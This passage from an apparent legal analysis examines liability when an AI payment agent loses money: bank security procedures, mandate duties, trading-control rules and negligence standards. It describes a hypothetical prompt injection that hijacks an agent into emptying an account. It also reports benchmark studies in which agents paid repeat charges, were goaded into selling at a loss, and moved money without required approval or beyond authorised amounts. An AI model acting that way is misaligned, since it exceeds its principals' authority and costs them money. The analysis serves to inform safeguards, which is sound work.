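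Courts have differed on whether a spending limit is a security procedure. Lynch agreed with the trial court that transfer limits were not security procedures and therefore had no bearing on whether the bank's procedure was commercially reasonable. In *Choice Escrow*, neither side disputed that the limits were security procedures, and the court took them into account. This matters for AI agents because a spending limit may be the only restriction that an agent cannot get around by persuasion.

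A customer can avoid the problem by instructing the bank not to accept certain orders, for example those above $25,000 without a named person's approval. A bank that ignores such an instruction cannot use its security procedure to shift the loss to the customer if it had a reasonable opportunity to act and the instruction did not violate the parties' agreement. New York has accepted instructions "evidenced by a record" since 3 June 2026, which should remove doubts about electronic ones. The instruction must be clear. Choice had asked whether the bank could limit foreign wires, and the court held that this was only an inquiry.

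A business that sues its bank risks adding legal fees to its loss. Choice, which had lost $440,000, had agreed to cover certain costs that BancorpSouth incurred, and the appeals court allowed the bank to pursue Choice for its legal fees.

### The English bank's mandate

English law starts from the bank's mandate, the terms on which a customer authorises the bank to make payments. In the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Leggatt (2023) described the bank's duty to follow the mandate as strict. The bank must promptly make any payment the customer has authorised, however unwise it seems. If it makes a payment without the customer's authority, it cannot debit the customer's account for it.

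The Payment Services Regulations also apply to business accounts, but larger businesses can agree to give up some of the protections, including the rule that the bank must prove a payment was authorised. The reimbursement scheme for people tricked into sending money covers only consumers, charities and very small businesses.

When somebody acts for a customer, the bank must also make inquiries before carrying out that agent's instruction if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the agent is defrauding the customer. This is called the Quincecare duty, after the case that established it.

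The leading example is *Singularis*. In 2009, Maan Al Sanea, the chairman and sole shareholder of Singularis, had the company's investment bank, Daiwa, send about $204 million to other businesses in eight payments. Daiwa knew that his business group was in serious financial trouble and that Singularis might have other creditors. Daiwa's staff recognised that somebody should monitor the account closely, but nobody did.

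In *Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd*, Hale (2019) held Daiwa liable. Daiwa argued that Al Sanea's fraud was Singularis's own, but Hale refused to attribute it to the company because Daiwa's duty existed to protect companies against this kind of theft by a trusted agent. The trial judge had reduced the damages by 25% for the fault of Al Sanea and the company's inactive directors, and that reduction stood.

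In *Philipp*, the Supreme Court confined the duty to cases involving agents. Criminals posing as investigators persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She gave the instructions herself at a Barclays branch and confirmed them when the bank telephoned her. The court held that Barclays owed her no duty to refuse the payments, because she had unequivocally authorised them.

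Leggatt explained the earlier cases as being about authority. An agent defrauding a customer has no actual authority to do so, and a bank that has reason to be suspicious cannot rely on apparent authority. Clyde & Co's *Apparent authority post Philipp v Barclays* (2024) traces the test to a dispute over a share sale, in which the buyer had reason to doubt the directors' authority but did not ask for evidence that the board had approved the deal. According to *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026), the Court of Appeal has confirmed that a bank needs to inquire only where it has reason to believe an agent lacks authority.

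### Can software be the dishonest or deceived agent?

The language of these cases does not fit AI agents well. Hale described the duty as protection against people for whom the customer is responsible, and Leggatt referred to an agent attempting to defraud the customer, which does not describe a program that pays a forged invoice.

If a judge treats the agent as a tool, the distributor is in much the same position as Mrs Philipp. A fraudster deceived it into giving its bank a genuine instruction, which the bank had to carry out. The result might be the same with a human bookkeeper. A bookkeeper who honestly believed a forged invoice would be doing the job the distributor had assigned, so the bank could say the payment was authorised.

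The customer has a better argument after a prompt injection that gives the agent an entirely new task, such as emptying the account. Nobody at the company wanted that payment, and Leggatt based the duty on the need to prevent payments the customer had not authorised. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a hijacked agent without finding that any employee was dishonest. *Singularis* also helps the customer, because Hale held that attribution depends on context and purpose. A court could attribute an agent's orders to a company when a supplier sues for the price, but decline to do so when the company sues a bank that ignored signs of a hijacking.

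Proving what the bank knew would be harder. If the agent logs in with the finance manager's credentials, the bank may think it is dealing with the manager. Its fraud software may have given the payment a high risk score that nobody read. It is unclear whether that score alone would give the bank reason to believe the agent lacked authority. At Daiwa, by contrast, employees knew about the warning signs.

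A business can avoid some of this uncertainty by contract. Leggatt accepted that a bank could expressly agree not to make payments it reasonably believes result from a trick. A company could also ask its bank to make a person's approval part of the mandate for large payments.

### Who bears the $480,000?

On the facts known so far, the distributor would probably bear the whole loss in either country because its own agent sent valid requests within the bank's cap, but one additional fact could change that.

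| Additional fact | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| The distributor refused the bank's offer of a person's approval above $25,000 | Distributor bears $480,000, even if the agent lacked authority | Distributor probably bears $480,000 |
| The bank had agreed not to pay more than $25,000 without a named person's approval | Bank probably refunds $480,000 | Bank probably refunds $480,000, because the payments were outside its mandate |
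| The bank's software flagged every payment and nobody looked | Bank may have to refund any unauthorised payments, as in *Patco* | Uncertain, because the bank may not have had reason to doubt the agent's authority |
| Another bank warned of fraud at noon on Saturday | Bank may have to refund the seven later payments, worth $280,000 | Bank may have to refund the same $280,000 |

The results in the last two rows depend on the distributor showing that the payments were unauthorised. If the court treats everything the agent did as the distributor's own act, an American judge will not consider the security procedure or the bank's good faith, and an English judge may follow *Philipp*. The distributor would therefore do better to argue that its agent had lost authority by Saturday afternoon, when a reasonable bookkeeper would have questioned another $40,000 invoice, and that after the warning the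 bank could no longer rely on the agent's apparent authority.

In England, the amount the distributor recovers could also depend on the form of its claim. If it claimed damages and the judge made the same 25% deduction as in *Singularis*, the $280,000 would fall to $210,000. After *Philipp*, the distributor could instead argue that the bank had no right to charge its account and still owes it the money. That is a debt claim, which a court would not ordinarily reduce for the customer's carelessness.

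## What financial regulators require and what they have punished

The distributor sells goods, so financial regulators do not supervise how it uses its AI agent. If a bank, broker or investment manager gave the same agent access to money, regulators would supervise its use. Their most detailed rules for software that commits money cover automated trading. These rules predate AI agents, but they are broad enough to cover an agent that places orders, and they are much more specific about permissions and monitoring than payment law is.

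### The rules for automated trading

A US broker can let a customer's software trade on an exchange under the broker's own identifier. Some brokers used to pass these orders on without checking them, until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended the practice with the Market Access Rule. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that give customers access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

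The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker to set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for itself as a whole, and to reject any order that would exceed them. The broker must also reject apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size looks wrong. It must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. If a customer tells its AI agent never to risk more than $1 million, the broker cannot count that instruction as one of its own limits.

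A narrow exception lets a broker hand some regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to another registered broker that knows the end customer better. The first broker remains responsible for all the checks and limits. Each year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, says on its *Market Access Rule* page that this certification is based on firms' periodic testing.

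The EU equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

| Subject | Market Access Rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order | Credit or capital limits for each customer and the broker, plus checks on price, size and duplicates | Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages, plus a cap on repeated executions |
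| Who sets the limits | The broker | The firm, including for clients that trade through its direct access |
| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | The trader and an independent risk team watch in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Stopping | Automatic rejection of orders over a limit | Automatic blocks, and a means of immediately cancelling all unexecuted orders |
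| Annual check | Review and chief executive's certificate | Self-assessment and a validation report that senior management approves |

The five-second deadline applies only to the alert, but staff must then respond in a timely manner. The firm must also regularly test whether people with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. An email like the one the distributor received could meet the deadline, but leaving it unread for 55 hours would breach the duty to respond.

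Under the cap on repeated executions, a trading system must switch itself off after a set number of executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a cap would also be useful for payments. If the distributor's agent had needed somebody to re-enable it after every three payments, it would have stopped at $120,000.

The power to cancel all orders, often called a kill switch, does not reverse completed trades. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client was responsible for each order, which could be difficult if it runs several AI agents under one login.

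Testing is probably the hardest part of RTS 6 to apply to AI agents. Before using a trading algorithm, a firm must have testing methods that ensure the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", a demanding standard for a model that can respond differently to the same input. The firm must test again before a substantial update and record who made and approved each material change. It also remains fully responsible for software it buys. If the developer updates the model without telling the firm, the firm may break these rules without changing anything, so it needs a contract that requires the developer to notify it of updates.

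### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In July 2012 it installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran its automated order router, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg.

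On 1 August, the old code received 212 customer orders. It should have stopped once it had filled them, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares and never retested the code. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) records that the router sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes. Those orders produced more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

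Knight had received warnings before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., its systems sent 97 emails to a group of employees with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a very large position building up in one account. Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million but had not connected that limit to the router, so the orders continued. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or send automatic alerts. Knight had no emergency procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too.

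The SEC treated Knight's inadequate controls, rather than the technician's slip, as the violation. It faulted the firm for having no adequate checks where orders left the router and no automatic firm-wide limit. It also criticised the lack of procedures for installing code and handling emergencies. A second person checking the installation could have prevented the incident.

The SEC faulted Knight for its narrow response to an earlier error. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. A company whose AI agent makes a small mistaken payment to a supplier could repeat Knight's mistake by correcting the agent's instructions for that supplier but leaving its ability to pay every other supplier unchanged.

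The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the Market Access Rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The order called the violations willful, which in securities law meant only that Knight knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

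On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but mistakenly typed 58 million into the field for units instead of the field for value. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. Because a price feed was unavailable, the field the trader used to check the value multiplied 58 million by minus one and displayed -58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

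In its *Final Notice* (2024), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks, which a trader could override. One trader's order triggered 711 warnings in a single pop-up that showed only the first 18 lines. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders, and the trader then clicked "OK" in a final box to confirm the remaining $196 billion.

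That last box was an approval gate, but it failed because the trader approved the orders without noticing the total. If a firm let an AI agent answer such prompts, no person would have a chance to notice a mistake, and a soft block would restrict the agent about as much as an instruction does.

The monitoring did not catch the mistake either. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A third team's software filtered out all but eight of those alerts. That team emailed about the problem at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had noticed it and cancelled the orders. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation, and it lost $48 million.

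The FCA found that the main missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, which made it difficult to argue that the London desk could not have used one too. The FCA also criticised a $2 billion limit on each order as too high to be effective.

Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than a set threshold. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. A deployer could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent by raising its payment cap to clear a backlog and forgetting to lower it.

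The FCA fined Citigroup about £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, fined it another £33.9 million. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) reported that the PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) put more weight on Citigroup's history. The PRA had repeatedly raised concerns about the firm's trading controls from 2018 onwards, and the firm's own auditors had found weaknesses. Citigroup had fixed most of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had found, but the PRA still considered the failures "all the more egregious" because of the warnings. It also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately without following a trade through all of them. An AI agent that takes an invoice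 from one system, an approval from another and a credential from a third also needs to be tested end to end.

### Two Sigma's unprotected models

Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, used computer models to make investment decisions for clients. The SEC found that employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. The firm did not adequately control which staff could change settings that affected live trading. One employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments it would not otherwise have made.

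The permission at issue was the employee's ability to change the models, and colleagues who had recognised the problem gave the warning. There was no restriction on who could change the settings and no check on each change. An AI agent's instructions and spending limits need similar controls, because anyone who can edit them can change what the agent does without using a bank credential.

The SEC treated the delay as a breach of Two Sigma's fiduciary duty to its clients, and also faulted the firm's compliance policies and supervision of the employee. According to the SEC (2025), Two Sigma voluntarily repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, which also covered a separate violation of whistleblower protections.

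A firm whose agent made an expensive mistake would have a better defence if it had tested the agent, limited its access and acted on warnings. The Market Access Rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk, so a loss does not by itself prove a violation. The FCA rule in the Citigroup case requires "effective" systems and controls, which gives a firm less room to defend reasonable controls that failed. An investigator who knows how the loss happened may find it hard to judge the firm's earlier controls fairly under either rule.

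### What regulators expect of firms using AI agents

FINRA has applied its existing rules to AI without writing separate ones. Brokers must have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, whether an employee or a program does the work. In its December 2025 annual oversight report, FINRA warned that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority their users intended. It suggested that firms monitor agents' access, record their actions, restrict what they can do and decide where a person should review their work.

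FINRA also requires certain people who design or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies to register with it. It is unclear who must register when an AI agent devises a strategy from a short instruction. The most plausible candidate is the employee who wrote the instruction and chose the agent's permissions, because otherwise a firm could avoid the requirement by using software to design its strategies.

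The federal banking agencies have been more cautious. In April 2026 they updated their guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, reports that this was the first revision in 15 years and excluded generative and agentic AI. The agencies called these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and promised a separate request for information.

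The exclusion leaves banks without a detailed standard to follow, and customers without one to cite when they claim that a bank supervised its agent badly. Better Markets argues that it leaves banks to govern AI risk themselves without a formal rulebook, which slightly overstates their freedom. Banks must still operate safely and manage the risks of using outside suppliers, and examiners can criticise a bank that gives an agent uncontrolled access to payments.

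In September, 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI development. They warned that AI could threaten the financial system and wanted states to keep their power to oversee the industry (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with the banking agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their model-risk guidance. But the attorneys general were asking for new legislation on AI in general, so their letter is better read as a disagreement about the direction of regulation than as a specific objection to that guidance.

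Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state bank supervisors has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, but a federal agency supervises the largest national banks. The following month, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that banking regulators were doing more to contain AI risks.

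UK regulators also rely mainly on existing rules. Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, a financial firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. A bank that offers an agent to move customers' savings should consider before launch how the agent might misunderstand customers, and then check what happens to their money. A warning in the terms that agents make mistakes would probably not be enough.

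In the UK, the FCA or PRA can also take action against the senior manager responsible for the area where a breach occurred, if that manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB Bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 after the bank's move to a new computer platform left many customers unable to use their accounts. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without doing enough to check it. A manager who accepts a developer's word that an AI agent is safe could face a similar case.

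It is less clear what counts as reasonable steps when an agent makes thousands of decisions a day. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish guidance on this by the end of the year. That month the FCA also launched the Mills Review, led by Sheldon Mills, to consider how AI could change retail financial services, including through agents that act for consumers. Freshfields sees the review as part of a wider debate about how existing rules will work as firms move from AI that advises people to AI that acts under human oversight. The review's recommendations bind firms only if the FCA turns them into rules.

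In November 2025 Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed more specific guidelines. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess the risk of each and apply controls in proportion to that risk. The proposal covers AI agents and would make boards and senior managers responsible for oversight.

IMDA followed in January 2026 with a voluntary framework for agentic AI in any industry. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access before deploying it and to decide which steps need a person's approval. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable, as when an employee who has approved 500 correct invoices barely looks at the next one.

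The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties, but only for some financial uses. The systems it classes as high-risk include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, and those that assess risk and set prices for their life and health insurance. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. A deployer must assign competent people to oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027.

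An agent that only pays invoices or trades shares is not on the Act's high-risk list. If it also decided whether individuals qualified for loans and then sent them the money, the high-risk rules would apply to the lending decision but not to an ordinary payment.

### When a breach supports a private claim

People who lost money need their own legal claim. Whether they can base it on a firm's breach of a rule depends mainly on the legislation behind that rule.

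The Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives consumers an express right to sue. If a bank refuses to investigate the traveller's report of an unauthorised payment, she can claim her actual loss, a modest additional sum and her legal costs without having to prove that the bank was negligent.

US securities rules are often less helpful to private claimants. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that investors could ask a court to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and return their fees, but could not claim damages under the federal statute on investment advisers. A Two Sigma client who lost money because of the altered models would therefore have needed another basis for claiming damages, such as breach of contract or of fiduciary duty under state law. The Market Access Rule gives customers no right to sue, and courts have generally refused to let investors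 sue solely for a breach of FINRA's rules.

A breach can still help to prove negligence. In many US states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse counts as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person. Courts often give less weight to administrative rules. In New York, for example, breaking a state statute that imposes a specific duty can establish negligence, while breaking a regulation is usually only evidence of it.

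Investors who traded at prices Knight distorted could argue that the Market Access Rule was meant to protect them. In its order, the SEC said the rule was meant to protect other market participants as well as brokers and the financial system. But the investors' losses were purely economic, and courts often refuse to compensate such losses in negligence cases, even when the defendant was plainly careless. They would also have to show that they got a worse price, because Knight's orders gave some traders a better one.

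In England, section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets a "private person" claim damages for losses caused by breaches of many FCA rules. An individual consumer usually qualifies. A company generally does not if it suffered the loss in the course of business, and the High Court read that exclusion broadly in *Titan Steel Wheels v Royal Bank of Scotland* (2010). If the distributor were English, it would almost certainly not qualify, because paying suppliers is part of its business.

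Even an individual cannot sue under section 138D for a breach of the Consumer Duty or of the FCA's general Principles, two of which Citigroup broke. A breach of PRA rules supports a claim only if the PRA has provided for one. An individual or small business can instead complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which considers regulators' rules and good industry practice when deciding what is fair. For a customer whose bank supplied a badly controlled agent, a complaint may be the most practical way to rely on the Consumer Duty.

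English judges have also refused to treat every financial rule as creating a duty of care. In *Green and Rowley v Royal Bank of Scotland* (2013), two businessmen who had bought an interest-rate product from the bank were too late to sue for breach of the regulator's rules, so they argued that the bank owed them a similar duty in negligence. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the bank had not advised them to buy the product and the rules alone did not create the wider duty they claimed. When a firm does owe a duty of care, for example as an adviser, its regulator's rules are good evidence of what it should have done.

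Private claimants may find the regulator's findings harder to use than the rule itself. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so a claimant could not treat them as admissions. Under the English rule in *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943), an earlier tribunal's findings are generally not evidence of the facts in a later civil case, and a judge would probably treat a regulator's notice the same way. A claimant could still use the SEC's order to work out which documents to request, such as the 97 emails.

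Compliance helps a defendant most when a regulator has addressed the particular risk in detail. In *Choice Escrow*, the court measured BancorpSouth's security procedure against 2005 guidance from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a body of US banking regulators. The bank's compliance supported its argument that the procedure was commercially reasonable.

Compliance is less persuasive when the rule is only a minimum or predates the technology. Under the general American approach, following a safety statute is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still find negligence if the defendant knew of a danger the statute did not cover. A bank that met every rule for customer logins could still be found negligent if it knew that AI agents were using those logins to make payments at night.

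In 2021 the Council updated its advice on authentication to cover access by software applications as well as people. If the distributor could show that its agent had lost authority to make the payments, it could cite the new guidance against its bank to argue that a procedure built only around human users was not commercially reasonable. That argument would still depend on the bank having known about the agent.

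## Judging whether the permissions were too wide

Financial regulators do not supervise the distributor, so anyone who faults it for giving its agent a $250,000 credential will probably rely on ordinary negligence law. A court would compare the distributor's choice with the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable business in its position would have done. But when the only harm is lost money, a negligence claim often fails before the court makes that comparison.

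### Careless permissions and purely financial loss

Negligence law readily compensates people for injuries and damaged property, but often not for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that follows from neither. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered for the metal that spoiled in its furnace, including the lost profit on it, but not for the lost profit on four more batches it could have melted before the power came back. Judges draw this line partly because financial harm spreads easily, and one cut cable can cost hundreds of businesses a day's trade.

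A payment to the wrong account usually causes purely economic loss, which is hard to recover in negligence. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) cites the American Restatement's position that nobody has a general duty to avoid causing economic loss. In English law, such a duty requires a special relationship in which one party has assumed responsibility to the other, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. The taskforce's examples of this relationship include professionals who use AI in their work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce's position barely changed in its final statement.

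An accountant who used an AI agent to pay clients' bills would probably owe those clients a duty of care, and their contract would usually impose one anyway. If a distributor's agent mistakenly bought up the supply of a product, a rival that had to pay more for stock as a result would probably have no claim, however careless the distributor had been.

The deployer's permissions are more likely to come up when the deployer is suing. If the distributor sues its integrator for the $480,000, the integrator can argue that the distributor's own carelessness contributed to the loss. The integrator does not have to show that the distributor owed it a duty, because it is accusing the distributor of failing to look after its own money.

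The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks commercial users are more likely than consumers to face such a finding. It considers one appropriate where a user relies on AI even though an error would obviously have serious consequences. Its example is a motorist who knows the danger of soft tidal sands but follows an AI system's route across them, then claims the cost of recovering the car.

### What a deployer should have expected

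Herbosch argues that negligence requires only the general category of harm to be foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted exactly what the agent would do. The distributor needed to foresee only that its agent might pay the wrong person, not that it would receive a forged invoice at 18:00 on a Friday.

Published experiments make it hard to deny that people can manipulate AI agents into losing money. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic (2025) reported that the shop lost money and that employees goaded the model into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Newer models and tools eventually made the shop profitable, but people could still manipulate the models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

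In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), researchers had AI agents haggle over consumer goods. All the buying agents stayed within budget when the budget was at least the retail price. In other tests, some buying agents exceeded their budgets or paid more than the list price, and some selling agents accepted less than the goods had cost.

By late 2026 the best models handled money much better, but others still made elementary mistakes. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 tasks each. The agents spent small amounts of real digital currency on financial data from simulated sellers, some of which tried to cheat them. Of 960 attempts, 175 failed, and 119 of those failures included a payment or budget error. When a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases.

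Three models made no payment or budget errors. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received for a repeat payment, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, paid all nine. Chen and colleagues ran each task only once per model, and their company operates the service they used to run the models.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four leading models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In one task, the agents charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts. Nine tasks were closer to the distributor's case because the agent had to get a person's approval before it moved money. In those tasks, agents went ahead without approval or with the wrong amount in 41 of the 255 attempts in which they acted. One agent read that its request was still pending and transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650. Grok 4.7 committed none of these violations in 67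 attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon committed 17 in 64.

A deployer can also increase the risk by giving an agent targets and deadlines, even without changing its spending limit. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had agents trade second-hand goods in a simulated marketplace that did not reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer. All five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers, and all did so more often when the researchers added sales targets and deadlines. A company that tells its agent to clear every invoice by Friday may be making a similar mistake.

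These experiments are useful as evidence that certain errors were known by a certain date. A company that deployed an agent in early 2025 can more plausibly say that it did not expect duplicate payments than one that deployed an agent in December 2026. The failure rates do not show how likely a particular business was to lose money in a year, because the researchers chose difficult tasks and most real invoices are honest.

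A judge would not expect a small distributor to read benchmark papers, but the distributor should have read its supplier's warnings and noticed its own agent's earlier mistakes. An integrator that sells payment agents has much less excuse for not knowing the research.

### Lending a car and hiring a porter

An employer is normally liable for an employee's careless mistakes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that this rule, called vicarious liability, cannot apply to an AI system, which is not a legal person. A claimant suing in negligence therefore has to find fault with the deployer's own decisions. Claimants already do this in two older kinds of claim, where the defendant trusted somebody unsuitable.

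Negligent entrustment covers a person who lends a car to someone they know is drunk or cannot drive. In the analogy to AI, the bank credential is the car and the agent is the driver. The analogy is useful when the deployer knew of a specific weakness, for example if the distributor saw its agent pay two invoices twice and then raised the agent's limit. But the American rule generally concerns physical harm, so it would not help a claimant recover a purely economic loss.

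Negligent hiring is a closer match. In *Nahhas v Pier House* (1984), the company managing a London block of flats employed a porter without properly checking his past, and he turned out to be a professional thief. He stole a tenant's jewellery using a key she had left with the porters, and the court held the company liable. A company that gives an agent its banking password without checking how the agent handles forged invoices takes a similar risk. Herbosch thinks that choosing an agent clearly unsuitable for its task will generally be negligent.

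A company can test an agent on 1,000 forged invoices in an afternoon, which it could not ask of a new bookkeeper before they start work, so a failure to test an agent is harder to excuse. But a developer can update the model overnight, so a test from last spring may be poor evidence of how the agent behaved when it made the payment. Chen and colleagues recommend basing each model's spending authority on its measured performance, much like putting a new employee on probation.

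An honest, capable and well-vetted bookkeeper is still a risk if they can send any amount to anyone, so a court would examine the limits on an agent's authority as well as the choice of agent.

### When everybody else does the same

The distributor may say that other companies give their agents equally broad credentials. Industry custom is good evidence of reasonable care, because it reflects what people who know the business consider practical, but it isn't conclusive.

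In the leading American case, *The Tj Hooper* (Hand, 1932), two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. The Second Circuit accepted that the tugs would have sheltered in time if they had carried radios that could receive weather warnings. Tug companies did not generally supply radios, and many relied on crews to bring their own. The court still held the tug owner liable. Learned Hand wrote that "Courts must in the end say what is required", because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible device.

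Strictly, the case was about whether the tugs were seaworthy, but American courts have long applied its reasoning to negligence. English courts take a similar view. In *Lloyds Bank v Savory* (1933), the House of Lords found a bank negligent even though it had followed common banking practice in handling stolen cheques.

Hand's argument was easier because radios were cheap and reliable, and some tugs already had them. Many payment controls are also cheap, reliable and already in use. Businesses required two people to approve large payments long before they had AI agents, so the distributor could not call this control experimental. It would have a better excuse for not buying a specialist product that came out the month before the loss. CMS's *UKJT consultation* suggests that English courts will also consider standards, guidance and whether anybody validated the AI's output.

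### Comparing the precaution with the loss

How common a precaution is does not determine whether it is worth taking. American courts often assess whether it is with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947).

In January 1944, a tug's crew carelessly adjusted the ropes holding a barge, the Anna C, in New York harbour. The barge broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller pierced the barge's hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous evening and nobody noticed the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Other people's carelessness had started the trouble, but the court had to decide whether the barge's owner should also have taken better care of its own property. A distributor suing its integrator is in much the same position as that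 owner.

Hand weighed three variables: the probability of the accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent, or B < P × L. Because barges were constantly moving in and out of the crowded wartime harbour, Hand held that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours. He did not demand constant attendance, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Because nobody was aboard, the owner recovered only two-thirds of its loss from the sinking.

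The distributor could have paid its bank $2,000 a year to enforce a technical cap, which would have held any payment above $25,000 until a person approved it, or it could have had an employee review every invoice. Suppose that without either precaution the distributor had a 3% chance each year of losing $480,000, and that the cap would have cut that chance to 0.5%.

| Precaution | Annual cost | Expected annual loss without it | Expected annual loss with it | Saving before cost |
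|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical cap | $2,000 | $14,400 | $2,400 | $12,000 |
| Review of all 30,000 invoices, at four minutes each and $40 an hour | $80,000 | $14,400 | $0 at best | $14,400 at most |

On these figures, the distributor was careless not to buy the cap, but it could reasonably skip the full review. If it already had the cap, the full review would save at most another $2,400 a year. Reviewing only invoices above $25,000 would be much cheaper. If 600 of the 30,000 were that large, checking them would take 40 hours and cost $1,600.

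Nobody knows whether 3% is right, because businesses haven't used these agents long enough to produce reliable loss figures. But a judge could be confident about both precautions without knowing the exact probability. The cap is worth $2,000 if it reduces the annual chance of the loss by about 0.4 percentage points. The full review would be worth $80,000 only if that chance were at least 17%. The judge should also estimate the risk as it looked before the loss.

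The sum also leaves out several costs and benefits:

- The same credential could have cost far more than $480,000. Twelve payments at its limit would have come to $3 million.
- A cap delays some genuine payments, which may annoy suppliers or forfeit early-payment discounts.
- A reviewer would miss some forgeries, but would also catch ordinary errors such as duplicate bills.
- A 3% chance of losing $480,000 is worse for a company that the loss would bankrupt than for one that could absorb it.

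Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly. English judges weigh the same considerations without a formula, and American juries usually hear about reasonable care instead. The formula still helps explain why a court would not expect a person to check everything. Herbosch points out that verifying every output by hand would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

### The limits a court would examine

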